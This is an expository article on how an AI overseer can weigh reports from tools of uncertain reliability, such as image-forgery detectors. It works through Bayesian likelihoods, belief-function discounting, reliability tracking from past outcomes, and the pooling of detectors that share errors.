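0.26 × 68% + 0.74 × 10% ≈ 25%

An overseer that kept the original 50% for both weights would get 39%, because it would mistakenly use the alarm as evidence about the picture but not about the detector.

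A clean result instead raises the chance that the picture is inside the domain, from 50% to 59%. It lowers the probability of a fake to 4.5%, whereas an overseer who ignored the domain would put it at 0.6%. Uncertainty about the domain therefore weakens the evidence from a clean result as well as from an alarm.

Bovens and Hartmann found that when an instrument tests two different predictions of the same hypothesis, a first positive result raises confidence in the hypothesis, but a second can lower it again. This happens most easily when the instrument was unlikely to be reliable from the start, when an unreliable instrument would usually return positive results, and when the predictions would probably fail even if the hypothesis were true. The second positive result is then stronger evidence that the instrument returns positive results whatever it tests than that the hypothesis is true.

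### When fakes are rarer or more common

When the share of fakes changes, the ratio of 3 stays the same as long as the detector's error rates do, but the probability that a flagged picture is fake changes a great deal, and so does the alarm's effect on trust in the detector.

| Share of fakes | Probability of a fake after an alarm | The same, ignoring the domain | Chance of being inside the domain after an alarm |
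|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3% | 16% | 13% |
| 10% | 25% | 68% | 26% |
| 50% | 75% | 95% | 56% |
| 90% | 96% | 99% | 68% |

When fakes are rare, a detector that is working properly should seldom raise the alarm, so an alarm is evidence that it is not working properly. An alarm becomes slight evidence that the detector is working when fakes are common, because it should then raise the alarm often. In this example, the switch happens when 39% of pictures are fake, because the detector then flags 40% of pictures both inside and outside its domain.

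Test collections often contain about as many fakes as genuine pictures, which makes a detector's alarms look more reliable than they would be where fakes are rarer. Half the pictures in Li and colleagues' unfamiliar set were fake, and 83% of those flagged by the version with GPT-5 as judge were fake. If only one picture in ten were fake and the error rates stayed the same, that share would fall to 35%.

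The calculations so far assume that fakes are equally common inside and outside the domain. Bovens and Hartmann likewise assume that the instrument's reliability is independent of whether the hypothesis is true, and they treat the case where this assumption is false separately. It could easily be false in image forensics, since pictures from a new generator are fake and also unlike the detector's training examples. Suppose that 5% of pictures inside the domain and 15% of those outside are fake, which still makes 10% overall. The probability that a picture is fake after an alarm is then 22% instead of 25%, because more of the fakes are in the group where the detector cannot recognise them.

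### From a probability to a decision

Whether to reject a picture that has a 25% chance of being fake depends on the cost of each mistake. Rejecting a picture is a mistake if it is genuine, and accepting it is a mistake if it is fake. If p is the probability of a fake, the expected cost of rejecting is (1 − p) × the cost of a wrongful rejection, and the expected cost of accepting is p × the cost of a missed fake. Rejecting is cheaper when

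p > cost of a wrongful rejection ÷ (cost of a wrongful rejection + cost of a missed fake)

If the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold for rejecting a picture is a 50% probability that it is fake. An overseer that takes the domain into account estimates a 25% probability for a flagged picture and accepts it, while one that ignores the domain estimates 68% and rejects it. Over the 2,000 pictures, accepting every flagged picture would let through 135 fakes, and rejecting every one would wrongly reject 405 genuine pictures.

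The two overseers act differently on the same alarm whenever a missed fake is between about half and three times as bad as a wrongful rejection. If it is worse than that, the threshold for rejecting falls below 25% and both reject. If it is less bad, the threshold rises above 68% and both accept.

The overseer can also use the threshold to work out how sure it needs to be that a picture is inside the detector's domain. Suppose 10% of pictures are fake, and rejecting a real picture is as bad as accepting a fake one. The odds that a picture is fake start at 1 to 9 and have to pass 1 to 1, so the overseer should reject a flagged picture only if the alarm's ratio is above 9. The detector's alarm reaches that ratio only if the overseer was at least 86% sure, before the report, that the picture was inside the domain. If half of all pictures were fake, the odds would start at 1 to 1 and any ratio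 above 1 would be enough. A rule such as "follow this detector's alarms" can therefore be right for one stream of pictures and wrong for another, even if the detector works equally well on both.

### Shafer's discounting

All of this requires the overseer to estimate the chance that the picture is inside the domain and the rate of alarms outside it, and it may have no good basis for either estimate. The main alternative comes from the theory of belief functions, which the statistician Glenn Shafer set out in a 1976 book, building on Arthur Dempster's work. In this theory, a person divides one unit of belief among the possible answers but may leave part of it uncommitted. An overseer that knows nothing about a picture gives zero belief to both "fake" and "genuine" and leaves the whole unit uncommitted. In *A Mathematical Theory of Evidence turns 40*, Shafer (2016) lists this way of representing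 ignorance, and a simple method of discounting, among the things that attracted readers to the book.

Discounting weakens a report from a doubtful source. If α is the discount rate, the overseer multiplies every belief that the report supports by 1 − α and moves the rest to the uncommitted part:

new belief in an answer = (1 − α) × the report's belief in that answer

new uncommitted belief = (1 − α) × the report's uncommitted belief + α

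The overseer accepts the report as it stands when α = 0 and discards it when α = 1. Shafer introduced the rule because it seemed intuitively right, and Philippe Smets later derived it from a model of a source. Mercier, Quost and Denœux (2006) describe the derivation in *Refined modeling of sensor reliability in the belief function framework using contextual discounting*. The overseer adopts the source's beliefs if the source is reliable and learns nothing if it is unreliable. Combining these assumptions with the overseer's degree of belief that the source is reliable, 1 − α, gives the formula.

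To apply this to the invented detector, the overseer must first express an alarm as a degree of belief. *Reasoning with Belief Functions* (Pearl, 1990) converts evidence that supports an answer to degree p into a likelihood ratio of 1 ÷ (1 − p). A ratio of 19 therefore corresponds to a belief of 0.947 that the picture is fake, with 0.053 uncommitted. If the overseer believes to degree 0.5 that the picture is inside the domain, it halves that belief, which leaves 0.474 in "fake", none in "genuine", and 0.526 uncommitted.

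The best argument for this approach is that it requires only information the overseer has. Shafer illustrates this in *Response to the Discussion of Belief Functions* (1992) with a witness named Betty, who tells him that a tree has fallen on his car. Witnesses like her have been reliable 90% of the time, so he believes her to degree 0.9, even though none of them had ever told him anything about a tree. He does not need to know how often trees fall on cars, or how often an unreliable witness would invent such a story. He leaves the remaining 0.1 uncommitted, because the chance that Betty is unreliable is not evidence that the car is unharmed.

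An overseer can have a detector's record without knowing how the detector fails on strange pictures or how many of the incoming pictures are fake. It also doesn't need a full set of probabilities for whether a picture is inside or outside the detector's domain. Mercier and colleagues point out that the formula gives the same result whether the overseer assigns all of α to "unreliable" or leaves it uncommitted between "reliable" and "unreliable". An overseer with good grounds for a belief of 0.5 that the picture is inside the domain, and no grounds for any belief that it is outside, can therefore still discount the report.

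Mercier and colleagues also extend the method to sources whose reliability depends on the true answer, as a doctor may be good at recognising some diseases and poor at others. When there are only two answers, the overseer reduces the support an alarm gives to "fake" according to its doubt about the detector's reliability on genuine pictures. Suppose the overseer believes to degree 0.9 that the detector is reliable on fakes, but only to degree 0.5 that it is reliable on genuine ones. It should then halve the support an alarm gives to "fake" and keep nine tenths of the support a clean result gives to "genuine", a difference that a single record of overall reliability would hide.

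### The Bayesian reply

Pearl, a computer scientist who defends the Bayesian approach, replies that the extra formalism is unnecessary if the overseer has a base rate. The overseer can convert each discounted report into a likelihood ratio, multiply the base-rate odds by these ratios, and reach the same final probability. The detector's discounted belief of 0.474 becomes a ratio of 1 ÷ 0.526, or 1.9. If 10% of pictures are fake, an alarm raises the probability that a picture is fake to 17%.

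The conversion also shows an assumption hidden in the discounting. Discounting by half leaves a ratio of 1.9 for an alarm, and the same ratio in favour of "genuine" for a clean result. The Bayesian formula gives the first ratio if the detector flags 95% of all pictures outside its domain, and the second if it flags only 5% of them. Discounting therefore assumes that an unreliable detector was nearly certain to return whichever report it returned, although no single detector can have both flag rates.

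*Modeling Partially Reliable Information Sources* (Haenni and Hartmann, 2005) gives formulas for a source that is always right when it is reliable, covering both known and unknown behaviour when it is unreliable. If the source has an even chance of being reliable, and an unreliable source returns positives at random 40% of the time, a positive report has a ratio of 3.5. If nobody knows how an unreliable source behaves, the ratio is 2. The lower figure is a cautious reading of the report, and an overseer that knows the rate of random positives would ignore useful evidence by relying on it.

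A Bayesian overseer that doesn't know this rate can still calculate how much it matters. In the detector example, the probability of a fake after an alarm is 68% if the detector never raises alarms outside its domain and 17% if it always does. If the overseer considers every rate from 0% to 100% equally likely, the probability is 23%, close to the 25% it would calculate if it knew the true rate was 40%. If both kinds of error are equally bad, these two probabilities and the 17% from discounting all lead to the same decision.

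Pearl's deeper objection is that a belief function measures the wrong thing for making decisions. In his reading, belief in an answer is the probability that the evidence proves it, while a decision depends on the probability that it is true. Someone repairing a circuit wants to know how likely a component is to be faulty, not how likely it is that nothing else could explain the fault. The detector example has the same problem without a base rate. The overseer's belief in "fake" is 0.474, but all the uncommitted belief could also belong to "fake", so the probability that the picture is fake could be anything from 0.474 to 1. With a threshold of 0.5, the overseer cannot tell from the belief function whether to reject the picture.

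He adds that belief functions can violate a basic principle: if a person would believe something to at least a certain degree whatever the answer to a question, they should believe it to at least that degree before asking. His example is a puzzle about three prisoners, one of whom will be executed, each with equal probability. A guard who may not tell the first prisoner whether he will be executed names one of the other two who will go free. If the guard chooses at random when both of them will go free, the first prisoner's probability of execution stays at one third. The belief-function calculation, which makes no assumption about how the guard chooses, raises it to one half whichever prisoner the guard names. A prisoner who trusted that calculation might try to escape after hearing an answer that gave him no information about his own fate.

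Shafer answers that the principle is convincing only when a probability model specifies in advance what the person might learn. He adds that if the prisoner has no evidence about how the guard chooses, he cannot make a good Bayesian argument either. The first answer is weaker for a detector that runs on every picture, because the overseer knows beforehand that it will receive either an alarm or a clean result. But the overseer does not violate the principle when it discounts a single report and combines it with an ordinary base rate. In the example, the probability of a fake becomes 17% after an alarm and 5.5% after a clean result, and the original 10% lies between them.

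Discounting also requires the overseer to choose a rate, and that choice can determine the decision. *Interval-Based Decisions for Reasoning Systems* (2013) gives an example in which a person who believes a claim to degree 0.7 receives a second, independent report that supports it to degree 0.6. One action is best if the final probability is above 0.75, which happens if the person discounts the second report by less than 23%. With a larger discount, the probability falls below 0.75 and another action is best. A large discount is not always the cautious choice, because ignoring a sound report can also cause a mistake. An overseer that cannot say how likely a picture is to be inside the domain therefore still needs some evidence about the detector's reliability to choose a discount rate.

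## Estimating where a tool is reliable

A reliability estimate is an overseer's probability that a tool is right on a given kind of case. People have to make similar estimates about human specialists. Goldman (2001) asked in *Experts* how a layperson who can't judge a subject can decide which of two disagreeing experts to believe. He listed five kinds of evidence the layperson could use, and each has a rough equivalent for software.

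| Evidence about an expert | Nearest equivalent for a tool |
|---|---|
| Arguments for the expert's view and against the rival's | A heat map or other intermediate result, if the tool returns one |
| Agreement from other experts | Reports from other tools |
| Appraisals by people who know the field, including credentials | Published benchmark results |
| Interests and biases | The developer's interest in getting people to use the tool |
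| Track record | Past reports that somebody has checked |

Goldman thought that an expert's track record might be a layperson's best evidence, but someone who can't judge the expert's claims may not be able to tell which past ones were right. He answered that some claims become easy to check later. A layperson can't check the calculation behind a predicted eclipse, but anyone can look at the sky on the day. Similarly, after a detector flags a picture, the photographer may produce the original file.

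The alternative is to judge the question directly. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, a later reply to Goldman, calls this extremely unpromising because experts have the advantage of training. A language model is often better placed than Goldman's layperson. On Yu and colleagues' social-media pictures, GPT-4o alone was right more often than any of the four detectors. But its accuracy was close to chance on another set, so it can't always rely on its own judgement either.

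### What a description is worth

Nearly every overseer has the developer's description of a tool as evidence of where it is reliable. *Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs are Unreliable* (Faghih, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which language models chose between tools with original and edited descriptions. With the right edits, GPT-4.1 and Qwen2.5-7B used a tool more than ten times as often as one with its original description, although rewording a description does not improve the tool. The experiment measured which tools the models chose, not how far they believed the tools' reports.

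A claim of competence is evidence only if developers of good tools are more likely to make it than developers of bad ones. Anyone can write "highly accurate", so that phrase has a likelihood ratio close to 1. An admission of weakness is more informative, because a developer has little reason to write that a detector fails on landscapes unless it does. Descriptions are therefore more useful for ruling a tool out than for showing that it is reliable. Li and colleagues' cards served this purpose in the case of the face detectors and the cattle.

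A tool's description may not even show that the tool runs. In *RATED*, Chen and Liao (2026) examined the catalogues of four platforms for building AI agents and found that more than half of the tools had critical flaws, such as broken links or missing authentication. Their own system still relies on catalogue entries to score new tools, using how well a tool's name matches its description, which catalogue lists it, and how long its description and tags are. An overseer could calculate this score without running the tool.

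### Testing tools on each kind of task

In *RSure-Agent*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) built a record of test results for tools that analyse satellite images. They first examined 1,229 runs of earlier systems on three benchmarks. Among the tasks that depended on tool reports, 23% to 41% contained a wrong report from a tool that had run normally, and in 82% to 93% of those tasks the error reached the final answer. In one example, a tool measuring the area of small vehicles included a swimming pool and returned 507 square metres instead of about 34.

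To build the record, GPT-4o worked through 1,200 practice tasks with known answers, making up to ten tool calls on each. This produced 10,795 recorded calls. Liu and colleagues sorted the tasks into 21 types, such as counting objects or identifying a disaster, and sorted the calls by tool and settings. Each combination of task type and tool configuration received a score:

reliability score = (successful calls + 1) ÷ (all calls + 2)

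The added 1 and 2, known as Laplace smoothing, stop the score from reaching 0 or 1 after a few calls. A call counts as successful if it ran normally, returned a valid format, and belonged to a task that GPT-4o answered correctly. A combination needs at least eight calls to get an entry. If a detailed configuration has too few, the system uses the score for a broader one, and if that also has too few, it gives no score.

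A tool's score can vary widely between tasks. The object detector scores 0.926 for counting objects, but 0.455 for recognising when a description mentions something that isn't in the picture. On questions about what changed between two pictures, a mode built to compare earlier and later images scores 0.321, while a general mode that describes visible evidence scores 0.947. GPT-4o may have used the comparison mode on harder questions, so the gap in scores could exaggerate the difference between the modes. But an overseer that relied only on the tool descriptions would have had no reason to suspect a difference.

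When a tool returns a report, a separate call to the overseer's model receives the image, the report, the tool's intermediate results and the score. The model then accepts the report, rejects it or requests more evidence. The report needs stronger evidence if the score is low, but a high score does not make up for missing evidence. The table shows accuracy with GPT-5 as the overseer.

| Version | ThinkGeo | EarthBench | TerraLogic |
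|---|---|---|---|
| No checking | 21.1% | 64.9% | 26.4% |
| Checking without reliability scores | 22.5% | 66.9% | 29.7% |
| Checking with reliability scores | 23.6% | 68.1% | 31.4% |

The scores themselves added 1.1 to 1.7 points, or about five of ThinkGeo's 436 tasks, three of EarthBench's 248 and nine of TerraLogic's 545. They added 3.1 points on a second ThinkGeo measure, for answers grounded in the image. All these measures improved, but the gains are small, and Liu and colleagues give no confidence intervals.

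The effect may be modest partly because the record scores every call in a task by the task's final outcome. If nine reports are right, one is wrong and the final answer is wrong, all ten calls count as failures. GPT-4o made about nine calls per task, so the 10,795 calls contain far fewer independent results. An entry with eight calls could come from a single task. The record also reflects how the tools performed when GPT-4o used them, but every other overseer in the tests received the same scores.

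### How much a short record shows

The exported matrix contains the scores but not the number of calls behind them. One score in it, 0.900, could come from 8 successes in 8 calls or from 89 in 98. The overseer should be much less sure of a score based on 8 calls than of one based on 98.

The Beta distribution measures how unsure it should be. Suppose the overseer starts by treating every reliability from 0 to 1 as equally plausible. After s successes and f failures, the plausibility of a reliability r is proportional to

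rˢ × (1 − r)ᶠ

The mean of this distribution is the Laplace estimate, (s + 1) ÷ (s + f + 2). After three successes in three trials, the probability that the true reliability is below r is r⁴. The 95% interval therefore runs from about 0.40 to 0.99, with a 2.5% probability that the true reliability is below it and 2.5% that it is above.

| Record | Estimate | 95% interval | Estimate after one more failure |
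|---|---|---|---|
| 3 right in 3 | 0.80 | 0.40 to 0.99 | 0.67 |
| 80 right in 100 | 0.79 | 0.71 to 0.87 | 0.79 |

The interval matters only if the overseer can check the report or will use the tool again. For a single decision with no chance to learn more, the probability that the next report is right is the mean. Over the next 100 cases, the overseer should expect about 20 errors from either tool. But for the tool with three successes, there is a 6% chance that the true reliability is below one half, in which case the overseer should expect more than 50. A few early checks are therefore more useful for that tool.

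To apply Bayes' rule, the overseer needs the rates at which a detector flags fakes and genuine pictures, and has to estimate each rate from only part of the test data. Suppose a detector flagged 19 of 20 fakes and 1 of 20 genuine pictures. The raw likelihood ratio of an alarm is 19, but Laplace smoothing changes the rates to 20 ÷ 22 and 2 ÷ 22, which lowers the ratio to 10.

Even that figure is very uncertain, because forty test pictures can be enough to show that a detector is useful but are too few to show how far to trust its alarms. The 95% interval for the false-alarm rate runs from 1.2% to 23.8%. If the detector flags exactly 91% of fakes, the ratio of that rate to the false-alarm rate could be anywhere from about 4 to 78. When 10% of pictures are fake, the probability that a flagged picture is fake could then be anywhere from 30% to 90%.

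### Learning from outcomes during use

An overseer can also update its estimates as it works. *BaRe-Mem* (Feng, Huang and Poria, 2026) tested this with a language model that consults six others. These advisers are not specialised tools, but the same method could apply to any source whose answers someone can mark right or wrong.

BaRe-Mem has no fixed list of task types. It takes numerical features from the central model's internal state as the model reads a question and an adviser's answer. A regression then predicts whether the answer is right, with +1 for right and −1 for wrong. An outcome on one question therefore has more effect on the estimates for similar questions. After each checked answer, the system updates the adviser's predicted score:

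new score = old score + gain × (outcome − old score)

The gain is large when the system has seen few similar cases and shrinks as it sees more. In the simplest version, where all questions are alike and the starting assumption counts as one observation, the gain is 1/2 for the first outcome, 1/3 for the second and 1/4 for the third. If an adviser is right twice and then wrong, its score goes from 0 to 0.5, then to 0.67, then down to 0.25.

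The system converts the score into a probability with the cumulative normal distribution, Φ:

estimated reliability = Φ(score ÷ √(1 + uncertainty of the score))

Every adviser starts with a score of 0, which gives an estimate of 50%. The three outcomes in the example move the estimate to 66%, 72% and 59%.

As Feng and colleagues acknowledge, this conversion overestimates the reliability of very poor advisers. When an adviser is always wrong, its score tends towards −1 and its estimated reliability towards 16%, not 0. In their tests, the estimates stayed around 20% for advisers that were almost never right. By the same calculation, the estimate for an adviser that is always right would tend towards 84%. The estimates are therefore better suited to ranking sources than to supplying probabilities for Bayes' rule.

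BaRe-Mem uses them to reduce the central model's attention to weaker advisers. It also compares the expected accuracy of consulting advisers with that of answering alone, and chooses the better option. Feng and colleagues tested BaRe-Mem by replacing some of the advisers' answers with fluent but wrong ones. The table shows results for one central model, Qwen3-14B, on a mixed set of questions about science, common sense, reasoning and language.

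| | No answers replaced | Half replaced | All replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers alone | 66.5% | 66.5% | 66.5% |
| Always consults, no reliability estimates | 69.8% | 60.4% | 50.6% |
| Always consults, with estimates | 75.6% | 69.5% | 54.7% |
| Full system, which can also answer alone | 76.1% | 71.6% | 68.6% |
| How often the full system consults | 90% | 76% | 21% |

The estimates alone made consulting worthwhile when half the answers were replaced. When nearly every adviser was wrong, identifying the least bad one barely helped, and the model also needed an indication that none was worth consulting.

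The system learned from few outcomes. Recording the correct answers to fewer than 1% of the questions, about 170, already produced a clear gain.

A second experiment tested whether it helps to tailor the estimate to the question. A lead model assigned 6,404 small questions, taken from a set of multi-step problems called MuSiQue, to a pool of workers. For all six lead models tested, the workers solved more questions when the lead model chose them using BaRe-Mem's estimate than when it used a plain count of past successes. The gain ranged from 1.4 to 6.9 percentage points, so for some lead models the plain count did almost as well.

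BaRe-Mem gives old and new outcomes the same weight, so their order doesn't affect the final estimate. This is sensible if a tool never changes, but a developer may update it or its server may go down. In the simplest version of BaRe-Mem's update rule, a tool with 100 successes would have to fail 100 times in a row before its estimate returned to one half.

Chen and Liao address this by discounting older results. Every time RATED uses a tool, it multiplies the weight of that tool's earlier results by 0.95. If all requests are alike, a tool with 100 successes now falls below an estimated success rate of one half after 14 failures. Discounting also makes the estimate noisier, because the weights of past results never add up to more than 20. For a tool with a constant 80% success rate, the estimate would mostly vary between about 67% and 93%.

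Chen and Liao tested RATED by simulating permanent outages. With a 30% failure rate, it selected a failed tool in 2.9% of steps, compared with 86.2% for an existing retriever that ranks tools by how well they match the request. Most of that difference did not come from learning, because RATED without feedback selected failed tools in only 19.4% of steps. A rule that permanently excludes any tool after one failure selected failed tools less often than RATED, in 1.9% of steps. RATED found a suitable working tool slightly more often than that rule, in 82.1% of steps compared with 80.2%, but trying up to three tools per request reached 82.9%.

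Permanent outages favour permanently excluding the failed tools, so the results of the comparison might be different if the tools recovered. RATED might not detect a recovery, because it discounts a tool's past record only when it uses the tool. A bad record therefore keeps its weight while the tool is unused.

RATED also estimates a different kind of reliability, because it counts a call as a success if the tool runs without an error or a timeout. If a face detector ran normally but returned 0.95 for a photograph of cattle, RATED would still raise its estimate of the detector's reliability.

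### An algorithm for specialists that abstain

None of these methods requires a tool to detect when a case is outside its competence. *Using and Combining Predictors That Specialize* (Freund, Schapire and colleagues, 1997) studies predictors that do this, in the sense that each may abstain on some cases. Its algorithm learns how much weight to give each predictor from the cases where that predictor did not abstain.

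Suppose several detectors each give a probability that a picture is fake. In the version for probabilities, the algorithm works as follows:

1. Give every detector an equal weight, with the weights adding up to 1.
2. For each picture, average the probabilities from the detectors that respond, in proportion to their weights.
3. When the truth is known, update the weight of each detector that responded, and leave the others unchanged.

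The update is

new weight = old weight × (detector's probability for the true answer ÷ combined probability for the true answer)

For example, a system might combine a face detector and two general detectors, each with a weight of 1/3. Given a landscape, the face detector abstains, and the general detectors give probabilities of 0.9 and 0.3 that the picture is fake, so the combined probability is 0.6. If the picture turns out to be fake, the first general detector's weight becomes 1/3 × 0.9 ÷ 0.6 = 0.5, and the second's becomes 1/3 × 0.3 ÷ 0.6 = 0.17. The face detector's weight stays at 1/3 for the next portrait.

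The penalty for a prediction is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the true answer. Each time a detector responds, the logarithm of its weight changes by the algorithm's penalty minus the detector's. No weight can exceed 1, so the logarithm of a weight that starts at 1/N can rise by at most ln N. On the pictures where a given detector responds, the algorithm's total penalty is therefore at most ln N greater than that detector's. With seven detectors, the limit is 1.95, regardless of how many pictures arrive or in what order.

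The guarantee is useful only if specialists abstain where they are weak, but most image detectors return a score for any picture. Suppose the face detector and two general detectors have equal weights when they assess a genuine landscape. The face detector gives a 0.95 probability that the picture is fake, and the general detectors each give 0.2. The combined probability that the picture is genuine is 0.55, but the face detector's own estimate is only 0.05, so its weight drops from 0.33 to 1/3 × 0.05 ÷ 0.55 = 0.03. It will then have almost no influence on the next portrait, even though it is the most suitable detector for portraits.

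If a detector responds to every picture, an overseer can treat it as abstaining on pictures without faces by discarding those reports. The overseer can also enter the same detector several times, as a specialist on portraits, on landscapes and so on, and count each entry as abstaining on all other pictures. It then learns a separate weight for each entry, but someone still has to choose the kinds of picture.

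### Where the estimates break down

Even 21 kinds of task can be too few to show where a tool is reliable. Liu and colleagues note that a detector may recognise that an object is present but miss many objects when they are small and crowded. A single score for "counting objects" covers both a few aircraft on a runway and hundreds of cars in a car park.

Dividing tasks into finer types soon leaves too little data on each type. Liu and colleagues' detailed matrix has 21 task types and 88 configurations, which gives 1,848 possible entries. Even if all 10,795 calls had been spread evenly, each entry would have averaged fewer than six, below the minimum of eight. In practice, only 18 of the 88 configurations have a score for any task type. Four successes in five calls give a 95% interval from 0.36 to 0.96, so such a short record is weak evidence of whether a tool is any good.

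Their system handles this by switching between the detailed and the broad score at eight calls. A more gradual method starts each detailed estimate at the broad average. Suppose a tool is right 80% of the time overall, and the overseer treats this as eight successes in ten earlier cases. If the tool is then right on one of five landscapes, the estimate for landscapes is (8 + 1) ÷ (10 + 5) = 0.60. Laplace smoothing on the five landscapes alone would give 0.29. The broad average matters less as more landscapes arrive. The overseer still has to decide how many cases the average should count for, and a high number would hide a real weakness for longer.

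New kinds of input are a harder problem, because no past results apply to them. BaRe-Mem's formula gives some protection by moving the estimate towards one half as uncertainty grows. A score of 0.9 gives an estimated reliability of 80% when the uncertainty is 0.1, but 67% when it is 3. AgentFoX's cluster records lack this protection, because the system matches every picture to the nearest cluster. Even BaRe-Mem's protection works only if the new input is unusual in the features that the system measures. Pictures from a new generator may look like ordinary photographs to the language model, and every detector may still misclassify them.

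All of these methods also require records of which past reports were right, and people often check only some reports. Suppose a news desk investigates only the pictures its detector flags. Among 1,000 pictures, 100 of them fake, the invented detector from earlier raises 95 correct alarms and 45 false ones. If a new generator then causes it to miss 60 of the 100 fakes, the desk sees 40 correct alarms and 45 false ones. But it would see almost the same numbers if the detector worked as well as before and only 42 fakes had arrived. To tell these cases apart, someone has to check a sample of the pictures the detector cleared.

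The results from Feng and colleagues suggest that the sample could be small, but their system learned from the benchmarks' answers. Even when the lead model judged for itself whether to accept a worker's answer, the memory recorded the correct verdict from the dataset. The experiments therefore don't show how well the method learns from an overseer's judgements, which may contain the same mistakes as the tool's reports. For many pictures, nobody establishes the truth, so the overseer can see only how often its tools agree. Agreement is a poor guide to reliability if the tools make the same mistakes.

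## Combining tools that share errors

When two detectors flag the same picture, the second flag may be new evidence or may repeat the first detector's mistake. Shared errors are mistakes that several tools make on the same cases because the tools share data, methods or blind spots.

### What a second alarm adds

The hypothetical detector from earlier flags 95% of fakes and 5% of genuine pictures inside its domain of competence, and 40% of both outside it. The overseer thinks there is a 50% chance that the picture is inside this domain. One alarm therefore has a likelihood ratio of 3, which raises the probability of a fake from 10% to 25%. Suppose a second detector with the same error rates also raises the alarm.

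If the detectors are independent, meaning that their domains and mistakes are unrelated, the overseer can multiply the two ratios to get 3 × 3 = 9. The odds of a fake rise from 1:9 to 9:9, which is a probability of 50%.

If the second detector is a copy of the first, it sounds an alarm whenever the first does. Two alarms are then as probable as one, for both fake and genuine pictures, so the likelihood ratio stays at 3 and the probability that the picture is fake stays at 25%.

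Many real pairs fall between these extremes. Suppose both detectors learned from the same collection, so that any picture is either inside both domains or outside both, but their errors are otherwise independent. As with a single alarm, the overseer averages over the two situations:

probability of two alarms if fake = 0.5 × 0.95² + 0.5 × 0.40² = 0.531

probability of two alarms if genuine = 0.5 × 0.05² + 0.5 × 0.40² = 0.081

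likelihood ratio = 0.531 ÷ 0.081 ≈ 6.5

The odds become 6.5 to 9, a probability of 42%. The second alarm is weaker evidence than an independent one would be, because nearly all double false alarms come from pictures outside the shared domain. Among 1,800 genuine pictures, half of them inside that domain, the overseer should expect about 146 double alarms, 144 of them on pictures outside it.

The detectors may also make the same mistakes outside their domain, for instance if heavy compression causes the same errors in both. Each 0.40² in the calculation then becomes 0.40, and the ratio drops to 3.2. Adding more detectors of this kind would not help much, because the ratio for unanimous alarms could never exceed 3.5.

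The last column of the table shows how many independent alarms the two alarms are equivalent to (the logarithm of their ratio divided by the logarithm of 3).

| Relation between the detectors | Ratio of two alarms | Probability of a fake | Worth in independent alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 9 | 50% | 2 |
| Same domain, otherwise independent | 6.5 | 42% | 1.7 |
| Same domain, same reports outside it | 3.2 | 26% | 1.1 |
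| Copies | 3 | 25% | 1 |

Disagreement between two detectors makes it more likely that the picture is outside the domain they share. If the detectors are otherwise independent, an alarm from one and a clean result from the other cancel out, and the probability of a fake returns to 10%. But they disagree on 9.5% of pictures inside the domain and 48% of those outside, so a disagreement lowers the chance that the picture is inside from 50% to 17%. This is a reason to look for a different kind of evidence instead of consulting a third detector from the same family.

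### Pooling probabilities

Some tools return a probability instead of an alarm, and the overseer needs a rule for combining several of them. Linear pooling takes a weighted average of the probabilities, with weights that add up to 1:

pooled probability = w₁ × p₁ + w₂ × p₂

Logarithmic pooling averages the logarithms of the odds instead:

log(pooled odds) = w₁ × log(odds₁) + w₂ × log(odds₂)

In *Jeffrey Pooling*, Pettigrew and Weisberg (2025) use an example with probabilities of 40% and 80%. With equal weights, linear pooling gives 60% and logarithmic pooling gives 62%. According to *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024), the logarithmic pool is what someone would believe if their evidence were as strong as the average of the sources' evidence. It then asks why anyone should average evidence rather than add it up. Multiplicative pooling adds it up by multiplying the odds, which gives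 73% in the same example.

*Probabilistic Opinion Pooling* (Dietrich and List, 2014) argues that the right way to combine probabilities depends on what information the sources share. It defends logarithmic pooling for sources that have exactly the same information but interpret it differently. Multiplicative pooling suits sources whose information is separate, apart from some common background. If several experts each have private evidence that raises a probability from a low starting point to 90%, their combined evidence supports more than 90%, but no average of their probabilities can exceed 90%. The paper defends linear pooling as a fair compromise between people, but not as a way of using evidence well.

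For the two detectors, each alarm alone gives 25%. Both linear and logarithmic pooling return 25%, the right answer for copies. Multiplicative pooling gives 50%, the right answer for independent detectors, but only if the overseer avoids counting the base rate twice:

pooled odds = base-rate odds × (odds₁ ÷ base-rate odds) × (odds₂ ÷ base-rate odds) = 1/9 × 3 × 3 = 1

An overseer that multiplied the odds from the two reports would get 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/9, or a probability of 10%, as if neither detector had raised the alarm.

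None of these rules gives the 42% for detectors that share a domain. Dietrich and List note that multiplicative pooling is no longer justified when the sources' private information is correlated. They describe an alternative that treats the whole set of reports as evidence and applies Bayes' rule to it, as in the calculation of the 6.5 ratio. This requires the probability of every combination of reports, and they doubt that such a detailed model would be available in practice.

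Linear and logarithmic pooling also respond differently to new evidence. Suppose two tools give probabilities of 10% and 50% that a picture is fake, and the overseer then learns something nine times as probable for a fake as for a genuine picture. Linear pooling gives 79% if the overseer pools before updating, but 70% if it updates both probabilities first. Logarithmic pooling gives 75% in either order.

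The logarithmic pool's weakness is that its result can depend on how the outcomes are divided into categories. Suppose one tool gives 60% to "AI-generated", 20% to "spliced" and 20% to "genuine", and another gives 20%, 60% and 20%. Both put the probability of a fake at 80%, but a logarithmic pool over the three categories puts it at 78%. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) cites a result that no formula avoids both problems.

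*No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses* (2022) cites studies in which logarithmic pooling did very well on real data. But logarithmic pooling is sensitive to extreme scores, which matters for uncalibrated detectors. If one detector gives 25% and another gives 99.9%, the linear pool is 62% and the logarithmic pool is 95%.

### Inferring reliability from agreement

To choose weights, the overseer needs to know how reliable each tool is. In 1979 Dawid and Skene proposed a way to estimate this without knowing any of the correct answers. Their original problem, according to *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019), was to estimate patients' true responses from recorded answers. The method alternates between estimating the answers and estimating the sources' error rates:

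1. Guess the answer to each case, for instance by majority vote.
2. Treat the guesses as true and estimate each tool's error rates from them.
3. Recalculate the probability of each answer, giving more influence to tools with lower error rates.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimates settle.

*Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) gives the formula for step 3. The probability of an answer is proportional to

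share of cases with that answer × (for each tool) probability of its report if that answer is true

Multiplying across tools in this way assumes that their errors are independent once the true answer is fixed.

A small example shows why agreement can reveal accuracy at all. Suppose detectors A, B and C are right on 90%, 80% and 70% of pictures, whether fake or genuine, and their errors are independent. Two detectors agree when both are right or both are wrong, so for accuracies a and b

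2 × agreement rate − 1 = (2a − 1) × (2b − 1)

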